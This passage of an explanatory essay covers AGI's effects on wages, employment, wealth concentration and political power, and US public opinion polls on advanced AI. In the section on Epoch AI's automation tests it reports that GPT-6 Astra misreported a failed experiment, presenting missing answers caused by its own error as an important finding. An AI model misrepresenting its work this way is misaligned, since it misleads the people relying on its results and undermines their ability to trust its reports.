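hours of human labour + (computing used ÷ computing needed to replace one hour of labour).

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but growth does not require. He suggests that bottleneck work includes energy, food and logistics, and that supplementary work includes crafts, hospitality and literature. His main result is that computers eventually do every type of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Because human hours are limited, any bottleneck left entirely to people would hold back growth.

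A common argument for optimism applies the theory of trade to people and machines. Even if one country is better at making everything, it can gain by specialising and buying the rest from its neighbour. People might likewise keep the work where their disadvantage against machines is smallest. Restrepo replies that a very large country trading with a small one ends up making both of the goods they trade and setting the price of each. Computing would eventually be in the large country's position, because its supply would be very large compared with the supply of people.

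If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

*A* × (total computing + computing needed to replace all workers),

where *A* is now what one unit of computing can produce. A worker adds to output exactly as some extra chips would. The hourly wage is therefore *A* times the computing needed to replace an hour of that person's hardest work. People doing supplementary work that machines have left alone earn less than this, because otherwise automating them would pay.

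With AGI, the labour share of income falls towards zero, since computing capacity keeps growing and the number of people does not. Restrepo puts current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, and the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a worker takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, replacing four billion workers would take 4 × 10²⁵, about 40,000 times today's capacity. If capacity doubled every year, it would reach that level in about 15 years, and labour could then receive at most half of all income. After 22 years the limit would be 1%. With 10¹⁸ operations a second per worker, each date would come nearly seven years later. The calculation applies only if AGI exists by then, and it assumes that a machine needs as much computation as a brain.

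Workers can still earn a good income from a shrinking share of the economy if the economy grows much larger. Restrepo argues that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before. If they didn't, some of them could move to a zone without AGI, produce things in the old way and earn their old wages. The argument is weaker if workers in the zone also need land or energy, because AGI companies could outbid them, although Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of both.

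This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse, though it sounds more optimistic. Restrepo's old wage is the wage in an economy with no computing. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage is *A* both when machines do nothing and when they can do everything. Workers earn more in between, when machines do part of the work and make the remaining human part more valuable. In both models, therefore, AGI can take away what workers have gained from earlier machines.

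Wages also depend on the path to AGI. If computing power is the bottleneck, companies automate each kind of work only when it becomes worth the cost, and total wages rise along the way. If computing power is plentiful and software is the bottleneck, automation comes in jumps. A group of workers may earn unusually high pay because nobody can automate their last remaining task, then lose that pay as soon as somebody does.

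### What a wage cap looks like

Current prices give a rough idea of how computing could limit wages. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) cites measurements showing that Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task on a set of benchmarks. Suppose it could produce a report as good as an analyst's for the same amount. If the analyst needs four hours, hiring her is cheaper only if she earns less than about $6.64 an hour ($26.54 ÷ 4).

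The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the cost of a given AI job falls by three quarters each year, the slowest decline that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

| Time a person needs for the task | Highest competitive wage now | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $106.16 an hour | $6.64 an hour |
| 1 hour | $26.54 an hour | $1.66 an hour |
| 4 hours | $6.64 an hour | $0.41 an hour |
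| 8 hours | $3.32 an hour | $0.21 an hour |

The cap applies only if the AI's work is good enough to use. Suppose the analyst earns $60 an hour and spends three and a half hours correcting the AI's draft. The company then pays $26.54 to save half an hour of her time, worth $30, and gains only $3.46. While the AI's drafts need that much correction, AI hardly affects her wage.

Prices may also stop falling. The wage cap depends on what the same computing could earn elsewhere, and if AGI could discover valuable drugs, companies might not use scarce computing for routine reports. Customers already pay more for speed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic charges double for a version of the model that runs two and a half times as fast. At that price, the wage cap for the four-hour report would be $13.27 an hour.

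### Specialised machines and factory jobs

Workers can also lose their jobs to machines far less capable than AGI. An industrial robot typically welds, paints or moves parts, and does nothing else until an engineer reprograms it. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local US labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Some had many factories in industries that were adopting robots quickly, such as car making, and others had few. A local slump could have changed how many robots factories bought, so they predicted each area's exposure from how fast the same industries had adopted robots in Europe.

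"Robots and Jobs" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that one more robot per thousand US workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Each robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs, after allowing for the benefits that cheaper goods brought to other areas. Robots eliminated about 400,000 US jobs between 1990 and 2007. That was under 0.3% of the labour force, but the losses were concentrated in manufacturing areas, where finding another job was harder.

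Other countries have adjusted to robots better. Dauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that robots reduced manufacturing employment in Germany but that new service jobs fully offset the losses. Many factory workers stayed with their employers and took on different tasks. The burden fell mainly on young people entering the labour market, some of whom chose university over vocational training. The same kind of specialised machine can therefore have different effects, depending on what other work people can do and whether employers help them to do it.

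### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on general models uses data from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (November 2025) a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. An occupation counts as exposed if language models could help with many of its tasks. Employment for experienced workers in exposed occupations was stable. The 16% estimate adjusts for shocks that hit whole companies.

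Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 and replaced the adjusted estimate with a simpler comparison. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89% of its November 2022 level instead of 110%). The same measure showed a 15% shortfall in July 2025.

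The economy as a whole showed no comparable damage. Total employment at the companies in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even large changes in their employment have little effect on the total.

Companies were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, and basic pay hardly changed. The fall in their employment was concentrated in occupations where people used Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly used it to help with their own work, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience, which would affect new graduates first.

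Researchers still disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured a causal effect. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Rising interest rates and the end of remote hiring could also explain the gap. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, before and after adjusting for such differences between occupations.

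| Adjustment | Gap by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points (may be chance) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. Education explains about half, but this is hard to interpret. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be hurting them because it can do what they learned at university, in which case adjusting for education would hide its effect. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large companies and occupations exposed to AI.

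Studies of whole workforces have generally found smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and detected no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Several American studies have also found no widespread fall in exposed jobs. These results are consistent with the payroll data for workers as a whole, though a small group of new entrants could still be worse off. None of this research can separate the effect of general chatbots from that of specialised products built on the same models.

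Students seem to expect the job market to get worse. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while overall undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Business Standard reported these National Student Clearinghouse figures in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes lost 27%.

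Students who start a degree in 2026 will mostly look for work around 2030, so their choices show what they expect but are not evidence of what AI has done. They may be right, since software development is among the occupations where young people's employment has fallen. Or they may be overreacting to the news, and employers could have too few programmers to hire in 2030. The larger fall in graduate enrolment may have other causes too, such as fewer students from abroad.

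### How close AI is to doing a whole job

Benchmarks are a poor guide to whether AI can replace a worker, because they favour tasks that are easy to mark. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, the research group Epoch AI therefore tried to automate its own work. It gave AI agents three tasks that its staff had done, and the agents failed all three.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a larger test, with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff marked the results against a list of what they would expect from an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of work scoring 65% would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it.

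A manager would need expertise to notice the mistakes. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's charts and still produced a cluttered one. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis.

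In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found a wide gap between the two leading models by November, with Claude Fable 5.2 averaging 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level expected of a contractor when analysing a data centre. In research, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

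An 82% score does not mean that Epoch AI could do without 82% of its staff, because somebody has to find the missing 18%, which can take as long as doing the task. But once a model's work no longer needs that check, a company can hand over the task all at once. Epoch AI has already partly automated the making of simple charts, a task that Hong and colleagues removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Steady improvement in AI could therefore change employment suddenly, as in Restrepo's version of the transition in which automation has to wait for better software.

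Epoch AI's researchers do unusually open-ended work, so the results are a better guide to similar jobs than to call centre jobs. But the results show why total employment keeps growing even though leading models can prove famous theorems. Most jobs include some tasks that AI does badly, and employers still need people for those.

### Whether displaced workers have somewhere to go

Specialised tools usually displace people from one kind of work at a time. Software that reads X-rays, for example, does not threaten bookkeepers. A general model can spread into many occupations with little extra development, so people from several of them may be looking for new work at once, often for the same jobs.

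Specialised products built on one general model could displace people as quickly as a single general system. In Korinek and Suh's model, the outcome for workers depends on how fast machines take over tasks and whether any tasks remain, regardless of how companies package the software. A limit on how general a model may be would slow displacement only if it made automation more expensive or left more tasks that machines could not do.

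The pace of automation affects whether retraining makes sense. Suppose a displaced worker needs three years to learn a new occupation and hopes to spend ten years in it. If machines take over 1% of the remaining occupations each year, chosen at random, the new occupation has an 88% chance of lasting those 13 years. At 5% a year the chance is 51%, and at 20% it is about 5%. At the 20% rate, few people would spend three years training, and most governments could not design a programme that made it worthwhile.

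The general models of 2026 still leave much work to people, especially work that requires judgement and experience. New graduates have little of either and usually acquire both in junior jobs. If companies use AI instead of junior staff, they may later have too few people able to check its output. Acemoglu and colleagues advise building tools that teach their users, which would help whether the tools run on specialised or general models.

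AGI would leave people much less work than specialised AI would. They would keep jobs that others want a person to do, jobs that the law reserves for people, and jobs that aren't worth the computing power needed to automate them. Restrepo thinks these could include much of today's employment, such as hospitality and live performance, so AGI would not necessarily eliminate all jobs. But wages in those jobs would not keep up with economic growth, and workers' living standards would depend increasingly on owning a share of the machines or receiving part of the income from them.

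## Concentration of wealth and power

When people live mainly on income from machines, it matters who owns the machines. AI could concentrate wealth by moving income from workers to owners of capital and letting a few developers take most of the profits. It could also concentrate power, because governments and companies that no longer need workers have less reason to listen to them. Each of these could happen without the others. For example, a country with dozens of competing AI companies could still leave most of its people without a say.

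### Income from owning machines

The French economist Thomas Piketty claimed in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because rich people save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that his claim will probably hold in the future, although it was wrong about the past. Machines used to need workers, so when the rich bought more machines, each extra one earned less, much as a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, and each worker became more valuable. Once machines can do every kind of work, this limit on inequality disappears and nearly all income goes to the machines' owners.

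Suppose an economy consists of two households, the Reids and the Coles, with a total income of $200,000. Both earn the same wages, but the Reids own 10% of the capital and the Coles own 90%. The last column shows how much the economy must grow for the Reids to keep their initial income of $68,000.

| Labour share | The Reids' income | The Coles' income | Growth the Reids need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $68,000 | $132,000 | None |
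| 30% | $44,000 | $156,000 | 55% |
| 10% | $28,000 | $172,000 | 143% |
| 0% | $20,000 | $180,000 | 240% |

AGI might well bring that much growth, and the Reids would then be better off in absolute terms. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and if the labour share were zero, no amount of growth would give them an income. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models a milder case, in which automation raises total consumption but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less. In another version of the model, preventing automation protects these households' earnings but cuts total consumption by 15%.

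The wealth gap can also widen after automation is complete. If a richer family's capital grows by 7% a year and a poorer family's by 5%, the poorer family's share of their combined wealth falls from 10% to about 4% in 50 years. Trammell and Patel expect such a difference in returns because large investors can buy into private companies that ordinary savers cannot. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

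Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Under full automation, income would come from wealth rather than work. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would then move towards 0.75, above the highest that any country has recorded (0.63, in South Africa in 2014). Trammell and Patel think it would go higher, because richer people own more of the assets that would gain from automation. Houses make up about half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a cheap house gains little from automation. Of the publicly traded shares that American households own, the richest 1% hold 54% and the poorest half hold 1%.

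Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share can rise without approaching 100%. Investors add machines only while each new one earns enough to cover its own loss of value and the return savers require. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, every new machine has to return 33% a year, however many already exist. Fast progress raises the required return because machines become obsolete sooner. Capital's share might therefore settle at 70% or 80%. This is a serious objection to the forecast, but unless the economy has grown, the Reids will still have lost over a third of their income by the time capital's share reaches 70%.

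Workers might also regain income if customers insist on being served by people. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, suggested in a June 2026 interview with Patel that patients may still pay for a doctor who explains the diagnosis even if software does everything else. Trammell replied that a Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people with enough yurts and yogurt would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Neither claimed to know whether spending would shift toward human work, and Imas said economists lack the data on demand to tell.

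The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether inequality would matter if everyone were rich. In *Dos Capital*, he says he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and no ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He takes more seriously the fear that great wealth buys political power. He also doubts that humans would keep their property for long if AIs could do everything.

### Who would collect the profits

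Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect ownership of AI to be more concentrated than ownership of other capital. Training a leading model is expensive, but copying it onto more chips costs little, so the best product can take most of the market. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, writes that seven large technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia, and a few others control leading AI research.

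These companies do compete. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ten best models of late 2025 were within about four months of each other, so none of their makers had much time to charge a monopoly price.

Entering the AI market costs less than the size of the companies suggests. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which would occupy at most about 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million, before staff, experiments and failed runs. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a newcomer could match the same model a year later for about $23 million. Many companies could afford to stay a year behind, but far fewer can pay to train a leading model every year, especially as chips have not become cheaper to rent. Patel says an H100 costs more to rent than it did three years ago.

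Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit prices. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are now public, came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Opus is not Anthropic's strongest line, and one test is weak evidence about other kinds of work, so open models probably still lag the best closed ones by some months. But if an open model can do a job for $5 of computing, a company with a closed model can charge more than $5 only to customers who need the better model.

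Competition between AI models would not necessarily spread profits widely, because even open models need chips and electricity. Growiec and colleagues predict that once AI can do all work, physical equipment such as chips and robots will limit growth, and the owners of that equipment will eventually receive almost all income. AI software would earn a shrinking share because it would be plentiful. Trammell and Patel note that railways enriched the people who shipped goods more than the people who built the lines. The main concern in 2050 may therefore be owners other than the AI developers of 2026.

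### Whether specialised tools would spread the market

If companies trained every specialised tool from scratch, the market would probably have more developers. AlphaFold needed far less computation than GPT-4, an amount many universities and small companies could afford. Each product might still end up with one dominant supplier, because specialised software is as cheap to copy as any other software. But a monopoly over one product does limited damage, whereas the owner of the only good general model could collect money from almost every industry. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, which hardly affects the distribution of income. The owner of the only good X-ray reader would be in a similar position.

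If toolmakers can build on general models, which is usually cheaper, a large number of brands can hide how few suppliers there are. Suppose a company charges lawyers $100 a month for a research assistant and pays $30 of that to the developer of the underlying model. If the developer raises its price to $60, the company can switch to an equivalent model, provided one is on sale. Otherwise it keeps $40 instead of $70, and companies serving doctors and accountants with the same model also lose income.

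Toolmakers can use open-weight models to avoid depending on a supplier, but Aguirre's proposed restrictions on releasing powerful models could remove that option. His rules could make such models safer while leaving toolmakers more dependent on the few companies that can afford to comply. A competition rule requiring suppliers to offer every toolmaker the same price would reduce that dependence without releasing the model's weights.

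### Four decades of narrow digital technology

In the US, income shifted from workers to owners while computers were still narrow tools. According to official figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the labour share of income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, before generative AI was in wide use. That is a shift of $9.40 in every $100 of income. If owners received it in proportion to their holdings of public shares, the richest 1% of households gained about $5.10 and the poorest half about 10 cents. Wages also became less equal, as many displaced clerks moved into badly paid service work.

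Researchers dispute both how much the labour share has fallen and why. Imas cites research in which Atkinson holds the accounting rules constant and finds no fall. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites a 2015 paper by Rognlie, who attributes much of the rise in capital's share to housing and higher company markups. Housing is spread more evenly across families than shares are, so the split of the $9.40 above is probably too unequal. Demographic change is another possible cause. Average wages can also rise while the labour share falls, as *Resolving the automation paradox* argues.

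Even so, the American figures for the 32 years to 2019 make it hard to claim that specialised tools prevent inequality. In Growiec and colleagues' model, AI that remains a tool raises inequality at first, then lets it fall back because human thinking stays scarce and well paid. The American figures show no such fall by 2019, but they do suggest that narrow technology shifts income away from workers slowly. At the pace of those years, the labour share would take about two centuries to reach zero, whereas in Korinek and Suh's scenarios AGI makes workers dispensable in five or twenty years.

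### Governments and companies that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing it. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on human labour. A government needs taxpayers to fund it, officials to carry out its decisions and soldiers to defend it. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to avoid asking too much of them.

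AI could remove each of these constraints through decisions that seem sensible at the time. A company might hand purchasing to AI because its rivals have, a ministry might automate benefit decisions to save money, and an army might buy autonomous weapons because its enemy has them. Elections may continue, but governments would find it easier to ignore the results. The changes also reinforce each other, since companies that grow rich from automation can lobby for rules that allow more of it.

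Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but no longer control the economy or the state. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Absolute disempowerment is more speculative, because it requires both that markets stop serving people and that governments stop protecting them.

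*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) examines how AGI could change the motives of the powerful, by analogy with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty. A government that taxes its citizens' work gains from schools, roads and reliable courts, while one funded by oil has to pay only for getting the oil to port. AGI could put every government in a similar position, with revenue coming from a few AI companies instead of oil. Corporate taxes provide 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would see a rise in the corporate tax share towards those levels as a sign that the curse had begun. They expect it to be stronger than the resource curse, because oil eventually runs out and oil states still need people to run them.

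Oil states have differed more than the word "curse" suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Oman shows that a government can look after people whose taxes it doesn't need. But Omanis depended on the sultan choosing to do so, and Drago and Laine fear a similar dependence.

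Jedlička objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a society sliding into disaster without meaningful opposition. In his view, it includes the feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out strikes, protests, political movements and other reactions that would slow the decline. He expects serious conflict before AI reaches its full ability, because people will react to what they think is coming. This criticism is convincing for the scenario's early stages, when employers and armies still need people, but it applies less to a later stage in which strikes no longer stop anything and software identifies the organisers before they meet.

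Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about that stage. They argue that people can have power because they are able to destroy, as well as because production needs them, and that the ability to destroy might remain widespread. Kulveit replied in a comment on their essay that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines. Rulers would also have a reason to control a population more tightly if it could make such weapons. His reply is persuasive, and few people would want democracy to depend on a threat of destruction anyway.

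Pensioners are a better reason for hope, because their example shows that political rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. But pensioners live among workers who share their interests, and those rights have not yet been tested in a democracy where hardly anyone works.

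Specialised tools would protect against the intelligence curse by keeping most citizens economically useful for longer, but they would protect less well against repression. Face recognition, armed drones and software that predicts unrest are all specialised, and a government could use them to replace police officers and soldiers while still relying on its citizens' taxes. A country that renounced AGI would need separate limits on such systems.

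### Sharing the ownership or the income

If people could no longer earn income from labour, governments could give them a share of the capital or a share of the income from it. Suppose the labour share in the two-household economy has fallen to zero, leaving the Reids with $20,000. If the government puts 30% of all capital into a fund that both households own equally, the Reids' income rises to $44,000. A 30% tax on capital income, paid out equally, gives them the same amount. To restore the Reids' original 34% share of total income, the fund would need to hold 60% of all capital.

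With a stake, the Reids own an asset, while the tax leaves them dependent on each new government to keep paying. Imas called reliance on a cheque from elected officials "really dangerous" for people who have no other income. Growiec and colleagues also prefer stakes, provided that nobody can sell or accumulate them, because ownership would otherwise concentrate again. The table shows how they and other economists assess the main proposals.

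| Proposal | What it spreads | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal capital stakes for all citizens | Ownership and income | Someone must choose which companies to include, and returns take time |
| Tax on capital or computing, paid out as a basic income | Income | Owners can move investment abroad |
| Auctioned permits to build chips and robots, with a dividend for citizens | Income | Inspectors must monitor construction closely |
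| Tax on consumption, paid out as a basic income | Income | It misses resources that AI systems use for their own operations |
| Tax on each unit of text that AI models process | Income, for a time | AI software earns a shrinking share of income |

A public fund can hold shares in companies on everyone's behalf. Norway's oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Holding shares in many companies also avoids relying on one. If a government gave its citizens shares only in today's leading AI developer, a robot maker might be taking all the profits ten years later. Trammell suggests buying shares with money from a broad tax, which would avoid confiscating a particular company because it is well known to voters.

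Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend relying on consumption taxes when AI first displaces labour, and taxing AGI systems once those systems absorb much of what the economy produces. They compare the later tax to a harvest, because taking more now leaves less to grow. The best rate therefore depends on how much people value the future.

Taxing capital is hard while countries compete for it. An investor who dislikes a new tax cannot easily move an existing factory but can build the next one elsewhere. Trammell and Patel estimate that if the investor earns 5% a year and reinvests all of it abroad, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. With returns of 100%, this takes a year. Governments would therefore need to agree on a tax, but a country that refused to join could attract enough investment to outgrow the rest.

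In poorer countries, a national fund would have little to collect if foreigners owned the AI companies and the chips, and cheap labour would no longer attract factories. Natural resources would not make up for this, as they account for only about 5% of world income. None of the national schemes in the table solves this problem unless rich countries share the proceeds, an idea that Trammell and Patel themselves call utopian.

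### Whether the remedies must come first

Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with strong democracies did not. Norway, for example, had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil. By analogy, societies should settle who owns AI's gains while workers can still bargain. Promises from developers are a poor substitute, because developers can try to withdraw them. OpenAI originally limited how much of AGI's profits it could keep, with the rest going to the world, but by April 2025 it was already trying to remove the limit.

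There are also reasons to wait. Albrecht warns that a tax on capital hurts workers for as long as they need machines to work with. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax means a machine must return 10% before anyone will build it. Companies then build fewer machines, and workers produce and earn less. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution becomes easier after full automation, because governments no longer need to reward hard work. Democracies can also act fast in an emergency, as they did during the pandemic. But Imas fears a slow decline more than a sudden one. American telephone operators lost their jobs to machines over about twenty years, and many ended up in worse-paid work without anyone treating it as an emergency.

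These arguments favour delaying high taxes on capital more than delaying a fund. A fund can begin small, with money from consumption taxes, and it needs time to grow. If each year it acquired 3% of the capital it did not yet own, it would reach the 60% the Reids need in about 30 years. If AGI arrived after five years, the fund would hold only 14%. Reaching 60% in five years would mean acquiring about 17% a year, which owners would fight much harder. Workers who want such a fund have more leverage in 2026 than they may have later, because most employers still cannot operate without them.

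## What surveys find about public preferences

Aguirre wants humanity as a whole to decide whether to build AGI, and OpenAI also says that people should help shape the future. Polls in the United States have repeatedly found that most people say they want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules. But none of the polls discussed here asks people to choose between AGI and specialised tools, so readers can only infer that preference from answers to questions about speed, safety, autonomy and ability.

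### The 2025 survey on expert-level and superhuman AI

The closest thing to a poll on AGI comes from the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Aguirre heads. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

Respondents to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) first read a description of "expert-level AI", defined as autonomous AI that "can independently pursue complex goals" and can match skilled professionals at many kinds of work. The description gave seven examples, such as running a scientific project from start to finish, treating patients as well as a specialist, and carrying out a business plan over several years. It also included statements that several companies were building such AI, that supporters expected many benefits and that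 critics warned of significant risks.

The survey's description is close to Aguirre's definition of AGI because it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. A respondent who disliked the description may have objected to only one of the three. For example, someone alarmed by a machine that runs a company might have welcomed an equally knowledgeable adviser that takes no action, but the survey did not offer that option.

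A second description covered "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents also read that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but few respondents believed it would happen so quickly.

The table shows how respondents thought each kind of AI should be developed. The breakdown of the expert-level figures comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

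| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Answers that the pollster classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business, or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

Respondents who hold either of the first two positions make up the 57% and 64% whom the pollster describes as "not bought in" to development under current conditions. Bryson Gillette also gives the first figure as 56% in one place, perhaps because of rounding.

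Both sides could fairly quote these results. Only 17% of adults would rule out expert-level AI for good, and the same share are content for companies to develop it in the normal way. The largest group, 40%, would accept it if it were proven safe, but respondents were not told what proof would involve or how long it might take. Aguirre thinks nobody yet knows how to prove that an AGI is controllable. If the proof took fifty years, many in this group would be asking for something close to a ban, and some might change their minds if they knew that.

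### Reasons for and against

Respondents then judged whether each possible benefit was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and whether each risk was a good reason not to.

| Benefit | Good reason to develop | Risk | Good reason not to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases | 83% | Systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways | 64% |
| Education and health care regardless of location or income | 75% | Massive concentration of wealth and power | 63% |
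| Faster economic growth | 70% | AI systems coordinating without humans | 63% |
| Addressing climate change | 66% | Military surveillance and automated weapons | 61% |
| Eliminating dangerous jobs | 65% | Mass unemployment | 61% |
| Competing with other countries | 60% | Systems improving without human permission | 59% |
| New institutions for cooperation | 57% | | |

On average, slightly more people found the benefits persuasive (68%) than the risks (62%), but most still wanted development to wait. They apparently believe in the benefits and also want safeguards. The ratings do not show that people think AGI is necessary for those benefits, because the survey never mentioned specialised tools as an alternative. A respondent who expected such tools to cure most diseases could still call cures a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

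For superhuman AI, the medical benefit was "ending disease, aging, and death", and only 58% thought it a good reason, 25 points below curing diseases. The two lists also covered different kinds of AI, but this probably explains little of the drop, since competing with other countries appeared in both and scored almost the same (60% and 59%). Many people who want cures seem less keen on ending ageing and death, the source of most of the gain in Bostrom's calculation. The survey did not ask how much risk people would accept for a longer life, so it does not directly test Häggström's guess that most would refuse Bostrom's gamble.

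The ratings of risks are harder to interpret. Two thirds of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 23% called it a bad reason. Some of the 23% may think extinction is too unlikely to matter. Others may have meant that extinction is bad, since "a bad reason not to develop" is easy to misread. If so, the survey understates how many people took the risks seriously.

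### A choice between two packages

In February 2026 the institute commissioned another poll, to accompany the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It questioned 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes the two statements between which they chose:

- In Statement A, AI serves people and does not replace them, humans stay in charge, and society prevents concentrations of power. Children, relationships and privacy have strong protection, and companies answer for any harm.
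- In Statement B, AI progresses fast and without heavy rules. Safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

Respondents preferred Statement A by 80% to 10%, and 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Donald Trump's chose it. The institute calls this a rejection of the "race to replace" people.

The result can't show which part of Statement A people wanted. Suppose 30 of 100 voters choose it only to protect children, 25 only to make companies liable, and 25 only because they don't want AI to replace people. Statement A gets 80 votes, although 55 of those voters don't object to AI replacing people. It would also get 80 votes if all of them wanted every part. A voter who wants both fast progress and strict protection for children has no statement that matches their view.

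The two statements are also unbalanced, because Statement A offers voters several things they are likely to want, while Statement B, as the institute describes it, mentions no benefit of moving fast. A company that favours AGI would probably have focused Statement B on curing diseases, the reason that 83% had found persuasive a few months earlier.

The poll also contained narrower pairs. On human control, 77% wanted people to decide what to delegate and to be able to stop AI systems, while 11% preferred to give AI more independence for speed and scale. Preventing monopolies and sharing the benefits won by 69% to 16%, and making AI companies responsible for harm won by 72% to 15%. The themes are therefore also popular separately, though each pair still combines several ideas. The question on human control comes closest to the argument about tools, but it concerns autonomy rather than generality,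 so a general chatbot that waits for instructions would satisfy most of the 77%.

### Taking the packages apart

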